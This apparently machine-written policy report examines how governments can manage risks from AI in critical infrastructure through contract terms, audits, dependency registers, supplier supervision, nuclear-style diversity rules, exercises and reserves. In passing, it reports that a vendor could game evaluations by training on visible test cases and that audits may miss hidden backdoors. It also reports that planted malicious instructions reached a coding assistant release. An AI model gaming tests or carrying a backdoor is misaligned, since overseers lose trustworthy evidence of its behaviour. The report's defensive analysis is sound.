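GSA's seven-day notice may arrive too late to prevent harm. Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's letter-reading model installs a new version on a Monday and tells the agency a week later. At 2,000 letters a working day, the new version will have read 10,000 letters by then. If it makes 30 new mistakes in every 1,000, as in the earlier comparison of two versions, it will have mishandled 300 letters that the old version would have got right.

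The supplier might not have to give notice at all. In that comparison, average accuracy rose despite the new mistakes, so a supplier that looked only at the average would see no decline to report. An agency running a critical function should therefore ask for notice of every model change before it takes effect, and have its own staff judge whether the change is harmful.

Notice of a model change is useful only if the agency has time to test the replacement. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that GSA's clause pairs notice with access to the replacement and tests run by the buyer, and recommends that private companies copy it.

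The test need not take long. The agency would need to run about 600 letters through both versions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects one letter in 200. If the versions disagreed on 65 letters in every 1,000, staff would have to read only about 39 of the 600, which one caseworker could do in a day or two. To have the same chance of finding a fault that affects one letter in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 letters, so it would also have to keep checking after the switch.

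OMB's M-25-22 strengthens this kind of testing by requiring agencies to use test data that they define themselves, that resemble the data the system will meet in use, and that the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that could see the test cases could train its model on them, and the score would no longer measure how well the model handles new ones. The vendor must also give the agency enough access and time to finish the evaluation. This amounts to an audit right, and it is the memo's strongest term because it gives the agency evidence that does not depend on the vendor.

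A right to audit results does not let the agency see the model's training data or internal workings, so an audit would probably miss a well-hidden backdoor. The contract is also only required to let the agency share test results internally. An agency that finds a serious fault should be free to warn other operators of the same product, but it would have to negotiate for that right.

### Turning the AI off

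GSA's clause gives agencies nearly the control over disabling AI features that CISA and its partners recommend. The June draft let the government suspend a language model until the contractor fixed its performance problems. The final version lets the government suspend use at any time, without requiring a fault.

Even if a buyer has the right to stop using a product's AI, the rest of the product may not work without it. If a hospital can disable a sepsis warning only by shutting down its patient records system, it will probably leave the warning running even when it performs badly. The contract should list the functions that must still work when the AI is off, and the buyer should check them with the AI off during acceptance testing.

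Contract terms also cannot directly change how a model behaves. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. That may settle whether an agency is allowed to ask a model about a dangerous virus. But a model trained to refuse such questions will keep refusing them until someone changes it, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with the commercial version of Claude.

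### The cost of leaving

Supplier lock-in means a buyer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. Suppose an agency pays $3 million a year for a model and a competitor offers an equally good one for $2.5 million. If moving the data, rebuilding the connections and retraining staff would cost $2 million, the agency would need four years to recover the money, so it would not switch for a three-year contract. If better terms cut the cost of moving to $900,000, the agency would recover it in under two years, and the current supplier would have to compete on price.

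M-25-22 tells agencies to include terms that reduce this cost, such as clear pricing, data in a form another supplier can use, help with transferring knowledge, and rights to code and models produced under the contract. Rights to a fine-tuned model may be worth little if it runs only on the original developer's servers, so the agency should also keep the fine-tuning examples and its own test cases. With those, it can adapt a different model and check the result.

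OMB advises agencies to begin arranging access to their data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract, which works for a planned departure. But when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, some lost access the same day. For a critical function, an agency should therefore keep a recent copy of everything it would need if access ended suddenly.

GSA's clause also limits what a contractor pays towards decommissioning to 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure. If a $4 million order cost $1.6 million to unwind, the contractor would owe at most $1 million and the agency would have to pay the remaining $600,000. An agency should include that possible cost when it compares options before buying.

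### Evidence of compliance

In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that federal agencies had left out much of the analysis when they assessed AI risks in US critical infrastructure. The lead agencies for each sector, such as energy or water, had to assess the risks in their sectors by January 2024. All of them submitted assessments that identified uses of AI, but none had fully measured the level of risk, which requires combining how likely a harmful event is with how much damage it would do.

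Without those measurements, the agencies could not fully match safeguards to risks. An assessment might list a falsified sensor reading and a faulty chatbot without showing which to address first. GAO traced part of the problem to guidance from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS had revised its template by the time of the report, but the new version still did not fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix the remaining gaps quickly, and DHS agreed.

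Later evidence on agencies' own uses is also discouraging. Timing may partly explain why Brookings found risk information missing from the 2025 inventory, which covers a period before the April 2026 deadline. But the deadline does not seem to have solved the problem. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, October 2026) argues that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration.

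The Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded in September that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). M-25-21 had given major agencies 90 days, until July 2025, to convene such a board.

Agencies can also narrow the high-impact category through interpretation. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about federal hiring, including pre-employment screening. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that tools supporting the evaluation of applicants probably do not need the extra risk management. The two positions are compatible if officials form their own view of each applicant. An ambulance service could use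 the same reasoning to exempt a model that ranks emergency calls, as long as a dispatcher confirms each ranking. Classifying such a tool properly would require data on how often dispatchers depart from its ranking.

This evidence suggests that agencies which check themselves often leave the work unfinished, and that auditors and outside researchers are the ones who discover this. It concerns documents more than outcomes, so it does not show whether the systems, documented or not, are safe.

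### Paperwork and delay

Critics of these rules argue that they mostly produce paperwork and keep useful systems from the public. In a statement published by the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for much of the government's slow adoption of AI. GAO's findings partly support this complaint, because agencies spent time on assessments that could not be used to decide which risks to fix first.

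Some requirements also have little to do with reliability. An executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from its clause after criticism, but contractors may still have to supply related documents on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Documenting a model's neutrality also takes time that a contractor could use to test whether the model reads dates correctly.

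The cost of a review, including the delay it causes, can be compared with the risk it removes. In the earlier example, the water company's model was worth $15 million a year more than conventional software before allowing for failures. If a review costs $250,000 and delays the model by three months, the total cost is $4 million. A serious failure would cost $800 million, so the review pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one over the model's life by half a percentage point. At 1% a year, the chance of a serious failure is nearly 10% over ten years, so the review has to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. But if the worst failure of a parks department's mail sorter would cost $100,000, even a perfect review could not repay its $250,000 cost.

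The objection is therefore strong for minor uses and weak for critical functions. OMB accepts much of it. Its memo applies the minimum practices only to high-impact uses, exempts small pilots, and encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related systems. If five hospitals run the same model for the same purpose, they could share one assessment and separately test only what differs between them, such as patients and staffing. But a mistake in the shared assessment would affect all five.

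Regulators could also cut paperwork by asking operators for test results instead of descriptions of their safeguards. A record of how many deliberately wrong recommendations staff caught last month is more informative than a 60-page plan for human oversight. The most useful evidence that a fallback works might be a single page with the date the operator last switched off the model, how long the function ran without it, and how many people had to wait.

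## Powers over risks shared by many deployments

The rules and contract terms described so far apply to one deployment at a time. Twenty agencies could follow all of them and still choose the same good model, leaving the government exposed to a single fault in that model.

### How sound decisions add up to a bad result

Suppose 20 agencies each run their own software and can replace it with one shared model. The model would save an agency $1.6 million a year, after allowing for failures of the old software. But in 1% of years the model fails and stops every agency that uses it. An agency that failed alone would lose $10 million. Agencies that fail together compete for the same repair crews and temporary staff, so assume each loses $10 million times the number of agencies affected.

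If n agencies share the model, failures cost each of them an average of $0.1n million a year. In millions of dollars, their combined yearly gain over separate software is:

1.6n − 0.1n²

The combined gain peaks at $6.4 million a year, with eight agencies. A ninth would still save more than it expected to lose, so it would join, and others would follow until there were 15 and the combined gain had fallen to $1.5 million. The fifteenth agency would gain $0.1 million a year but cost the other 14 a total of $1.4 million. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality.

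The result is worse if the agencies don't know about one another. Each assumes that it would fail alone, expects to lose only $0.1 million a year, and adopts the model. With all 20 using it, together they are $8 million a year worse off than with separate software, and one failure would cost $4 billion.

Real losses won't follow this formula exactly, but the incentive is the same whenever shared failures cause greater losses than separate ones. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advances in AI are helping to tie financial firms more closely to one another through common technologies and providers.

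### A register of dependencies

To manage shared risk, a government has to know which models, hosts and components each critical function relies on, and what the fallbacks rely on. The register below is an invented example.

| Function | Model | Host | Outside data | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit letters | A, version 3 | Northern data centre | None | Temporary clerks |
| Ambulance calls | B, version 7 | Own servers | Map service | Dispatchers using mobile phones |
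| Water pumps | C, version 1 | Northern data centre | Weather feed | Engineers using mobile phones |
| Flood warnings | D, version 2 | Southern data centre | Weather feed | River gauge |

The functions share dependencies even though each uses a different model. A fire at the northern data centre would stop two of the functions, and a false weather feed could mislead two. If the mobile network went down, the ambulance and water services would both lose their fallback. Each operator knows only its own row of the table, so someone has to read down the columns to find the shared risks.

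The EU has built something close to this for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their IT service contracts in a common format. The register shows which contracts support critical functions, and supervisors combine the entries. When EU supervisors rehearsed the process with about 1,000 firms in 2024, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. A government starting its own register should expect poor data in the first year.

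Surveys cost less than a register, but they can't replace one. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44% of the model providers. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of the financial firms surveyed used OpenAI's models. So did 48% of the regulators, so a fault could affect a bank and its supervisor at the same time. But a firm that uses a model to draft emails counts the same in these figures as one that uses it to approve payments. The Bank of England also runs its survey only every two years, and a hosted model may change several times between surveys.

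A register would show an attacker which single component to attack, so few people should have access to the combined version. It could also fill up with trivial entries, as did the US database of key assets, which came to include petting zoos. Limiting the register to critical functions would help prevent this. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has argued that AI tools can help firms map their systems and find dependencies they would otherwise miss. However, a firm using such a tool would have to trust it with a map of the firm's weak points.

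In the 20-agency example, a register would stop the last five agencies from joining, because they would see that joining would lose them more than it saved. That would turn the $8 million loss into a $1.5 million gain. But 15 agencies would still join, rather than eight, because each would ignore the cost to the others.

### Supervising critical suppliers

A bank can ask its cloud company about backup power, but as one customer among thousands it has little leverage. Britain therefore lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and a third regulator then jointly oversee the services that matter to finance. When the regime began, Nikhil Rathi, head of the Financial Conduct Authority, said that one fault at a provider with thousands of financial customers could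 spread through the whole sector, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Form3, which processes payments, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. Supervisors could reasonably ask other suppliers to do the same.

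Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Banks can buy some of their models through the designated cloud companies, so the regime may cover an outage at the host. Whether it covers a new model version that makes the same mistake at every bank is much less clear. UK Finance, the banking trade association, notes that the Bank also expects important suppliers to be resilient even if they are not designated, and that its concerns extend to frontier AI developers themselves.

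EU supervisors named 19 critical suppliers under DORA in November 2025. They can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. A supplier that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service. Such an order is hard to carry out because it would cause the shared outage that the law is meant to prevent. UK Finance makes a similar point about a supplier that shuts down a shared service as a precaution.

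Supervision could reduce the chance of a shared failure, which few of the other powers can do, but both regimes are too new for anyone to know whether it does. The regimes could also make concentration worse if buyers treat a designation as a mark of quality. The Treasury has tried to prevent this by keeping financial firms responsible for managing their own suppliers.

Overseeing a small number of suppliers has a modest cost, although inspectors who understand large models are scarce. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A charge that covered only the inspectors' salaries would not discourage too many agencies from using the same model. In the 20-agency example, discouraging this would take a charge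 of about $750,000 a year on each agency that used the shared model.

### Limits on concentration

A government could cap the number of critical functions that use one model. There is a precedent in banking, where international rules generally stop a bank from lending more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or group of connected borrowers. That limit works partly because a bank can measure a loan in money and divide it among several lenders, but nobody has an equally good measure of dependence on a model.

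DORA requires firms to consider concentration before they sign a contract but doesn't cap it. Its recitals explain that rigid limits might hinder business and restrict firms' choice of suppliers. A cap could also force an agency to use a worse model.

A cap on each brand also doesn't guarantee independent failures, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Suppose the 20 agencies split evenly between two equally good models. If the models fail independently, the agencies gain $12 million a year compared with using separate software. If half of each model's failures come from a cause that stops both, the gain is only $2 million. A regulator should therefore set caps on whatever the register shows to be shared, which may be a data centre or a weather feed instead of a model.

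### What nuclear regulators require

Nuclear regulators have the longest experience with shared software faults. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement leaves the safe range. The system typically has several identical channels so that it still works if one part breaks. But if all the channels run the same program, one programming mistake can disable them all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission settled its policy on shared faults in digital protection systems in 1993. A company that wants to use such a system must assume that a shared fault has disabled it, then work through every event in the plant's safety analysis without it. If the plant would lose a safety function, the company must provide a different way of performing that function or an equivalent one, and document why the same fault is unlikely to stop both. The second system need not meet the full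 standard for safety equipment, which keeps its cost down. The main control room must also have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the protection computers.

Guidance prepared for the Commission in 1994 describes six kinds of diversity. Two systems can differ in their software, equipment, design, purpose, the people who built them or the signals they measure. For example, one system might react to pressure and another to temperature. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second one with no software.

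The policy's great advantage is that regulators can apply it without estimating how likely the shared fault is. A regulator could ask the benefits agency to assume that every user of its model gets wrong answers for a week, and to show that urgent payments would still arrive. The agency could not avoid the requirement by arguing that such a week is unlikely.

Industry critics have long complained about the cost. Plants kept ageing analogue equipment for years, partly because licensing a digital replacement was expensive and the outcome was uncertain. In 2023 the Commission widened its policy to let companies use a risk analysis to justify something less than a fully different system. This makes upgrades easier but brings back some reliance on estimated probabilities.

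Accidents are so rare that we can't tell how many the policy has prevented. The policy also covers one plant at a time, so a country could run short of electricity even if every plant's safety systems worked perfectly. In 2022, France had 12 of its 56 reactors out of service because reactors with similar designs had cracks, or suspected cracks, in their pipes.

### Joint exercises and stress tests

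Suppose each of the 20 agencies plans to hire 30 temporary clerks if the shared model fails, and all of them use the same staffing company, which has 150 clerks available. Each agency could pass its own drill, but in a shared failure they would need 600 clerks, and the company could supply only five of the 20 agencies. The agencies could discover the shortage without switching anything off by running a joint exercise in which they all send their requests to the company on the same day.

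Finance holds more of these exercises than most sectors. In October 2026 a British industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank of England planned a December exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous AI-related incidents. Its 2027 operational stress test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models and will examine how firms, and the sector as a whole, respond and restore services.

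International exercises test coordination between authorities. The G7's cyber experts completed one on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that in October G7 finance ministers approved "tabletop" exercises on frontier AI, in which participants talk through a scenario.

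Most of this work concerns criminals or hostile states using AI against banks. A failure of the banks' own models needs a different test. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's concern that AI agents at different firms could respond to similar information in ways that amplify market stress. Supervisors could test for this by giving each firm's system the same invented market news and counting how many try to sell. An outage drill can't detect the problem, because every agent would be working.

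There is little public evidence on how much exercises help. The US securities industry also holds a joint continuity test, and Traders Magazine described the October test as successful in its headline, *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* (2026). A list of what broke would be more useful to another sector. Exercises mainly reduce damage, but they can also make failure less likely if they expose a shared weakness that somebody then fixes.

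### Incident reporting

When a shared model starts making slightly more mistakes, its individual users may not notice. Suppose staff at each of the 20 agencies check 1,000 decisions a week and normally find 20 errors. After an update, each agency finds 25. Chance would produce a week that bad about one time in six, so no agency has much reason to report it. But the total across all 20 agencies has risen from 400 to 500, which chance would produce less than once in a million weeks.

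This fault would go unreported if agencies had to report only the incidents they declared. Under DORA, for example, a firm must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These deadlines suit an outage, but for errors in a shared model, agencies should also routinely send a central office their error counts and the model's version number.

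People may hide mistakes if a report can be used against them. To reduce this problem, US aviation has a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI could protect caseworkers and operators, though suppliers would probably object to sharing reports of faults before anyone had confirmed the cause.

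Reporting can't prevent the first failure, but it can shorten that failure and help other users avoid repeating it. Most of the work is in checking enough decisions to know the error rate, which any agency using a model in a critical function should already be doing.

### Publicly owned reserves

The last option is for the government to keep its own spare capacity, such as trained staff, equipment, or computers holding a model that no supplier can withdraw. Cash has long been this kind of reserve for electronic payments. In *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, Tronco (2026) reports that 92% of 25 central banks surveyed said offline payment options were unavailable or limited. If central banks have not arranged a good reserve for payments, other public bodies may well have done less for newer systems.

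A reserve sized for ordinary failures will be too small when many functions fail from the same cause. In the earlier example, the government had four emergency teams for 20 functions, and a shared cause stopped all 20 in 0.2% of years. The government would need a fifth team only about once in 500 years. Even if that team prevented $200 million of damage each time, it would save about $400,000 a year on average, probably less than the team would cost to employ.

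Reserves are therefore easier to justify when they are also useful outside an emergency. Clerks who can process benefit letters by hand could audit the model's decisions on normal days, and mobile generators are useful in any power cut. A stored model is cheaper than a team, but if it is a copy of the one everyone already uses, it protects only against the supplier withdrawing the model or having an outage. The government's computers would also need enough capacity to serve every agency at once, since all of them would need the stored model on the same day.

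### Comparing the powers

| Power | What it reduces | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency register | Nothing directly, but it guides the other powers | EU supervisors used their registers to choose critical suppliers | Staff time, and a list attackers would want |
| Supplier supervision | Chance of failure | Too recent to show fewer failures | Specialist inspectors |
| Concentration limits | Number of functions one fault can stop | Long used in bank lending, untested for models | Some agencies lose the best model |
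| A required second method | Chance of losing the function | Decades of nuclear use, but too few accidents to measure | A second system to build and maintain |
| Joint exercises | Mainly damage | Many held, few detailed results | Staff time and some disruption |
| Incident reporting | Damage, and repeat failures | Well established in aviation | Checking decisions |
| Public reserves | Damage only | Thin for machine learning | Capacity that is mostly idle |

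If all 20 agencies used the shared model, supervision that halved its chance of failing would turn their average yearly loss of $8 million into a gain of $12 million, compared with a gain of $6.4 million from limiting the model to eight users. But a failure of the supervised model would still cost $4 billion, compared with $640 million under the limit. A government that could not cope with a $4 billion loss would need to reduce the damage too. Exercises and reserves that halved the damage would, on their own, produce the same $12 million average gain and cut the cost of a failure to $2 billion.

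### Whether AI should be critical infrastructure

In the United States, much of the 2026 debate has been about whether AI should become a critical infrastructure sector in its own right, alongside the existing 16, such as energy and water. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the main case for it. It applies four criteria that CISA has proposed:

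- The sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would be debilitating.
- Existing rules don't adequately manage risks across the sector.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

Designation would let the government choose a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector, set up information sharing and develop security standards. ARI also wants Congress to let the executive branch set minimum security requirements. ARI's strongest argument is that a few companies build the models that everyone else's products run on, so a flaw in one model can spread to many sectors.

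ARI's best example is a July 2025 attack that put malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. ARI also warns that data centres could endanger the power grid they depend on. If a cluster of them disconnected automatically during a disturbance, the sudden loss of demand could destabilise a whole region.

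The third criterion is the hardest to meet. In 2023 an expert commission recommended designating space systems as critical infrastructure, but they still do not have that status. ARI notes that the commission acknowledged that federal agencies already regulated them. Opponents could say the same of AI, since information technology is already one of the 16 sectors. Who would lead the sector is also disputed. ARI favours CISA for cybersecurity, but SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, and that a new sector may add coordination problems.

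A more basic objection is that designation would protect AI companies from disruption without necessarily protecting the public from AI's mistakes. A data centre could be secure while a model running in it wrongly refused benefits in 20 states. ARI's definition of the sector is also very broad, running from chip factories to the platforms that deliver models to customers. Britain's approach of designating particular services seems better suited to shared failures, because it starts with what customers would lose if a service failed. The United States could adopt both approaches, but it should not treat sector designation as a substitute for supervising suppliers.

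### Carnegie's case for acting early

In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues argue more broadly that governments and companies should apply established practices for managing risky technology to AI in infrastructure. They want this to start now because changing course later would be costly and because they think the industry can afford resilience measures, with hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment expected. They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails.

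Bob Kolasky, who co-wrote the paper, is more specific about the infrastructure behind AI in *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that make AI possible so that one component's failure does not spread. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, likewise argues that keeping operations running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition represents security companies, which could profit from some of the resulting spending.

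Acting early faces two main difficulties, one political and one technical. Pendleton and colleagues recognise that many Americans resist new regulation and want to preserve the country's lead in AI. Models also change quickly, so a detailed security standard written in 2026 could soon require defences that no longer work. But delay has drawbacks too, as the water company example showed.

Governments can start with measures that would stay useful however much the models changed, while they work out what to require of the models themselves. A register can record a new version as easily as an old one, and a drill with the model switched off tests the same staff and equipment whichever model was in use.
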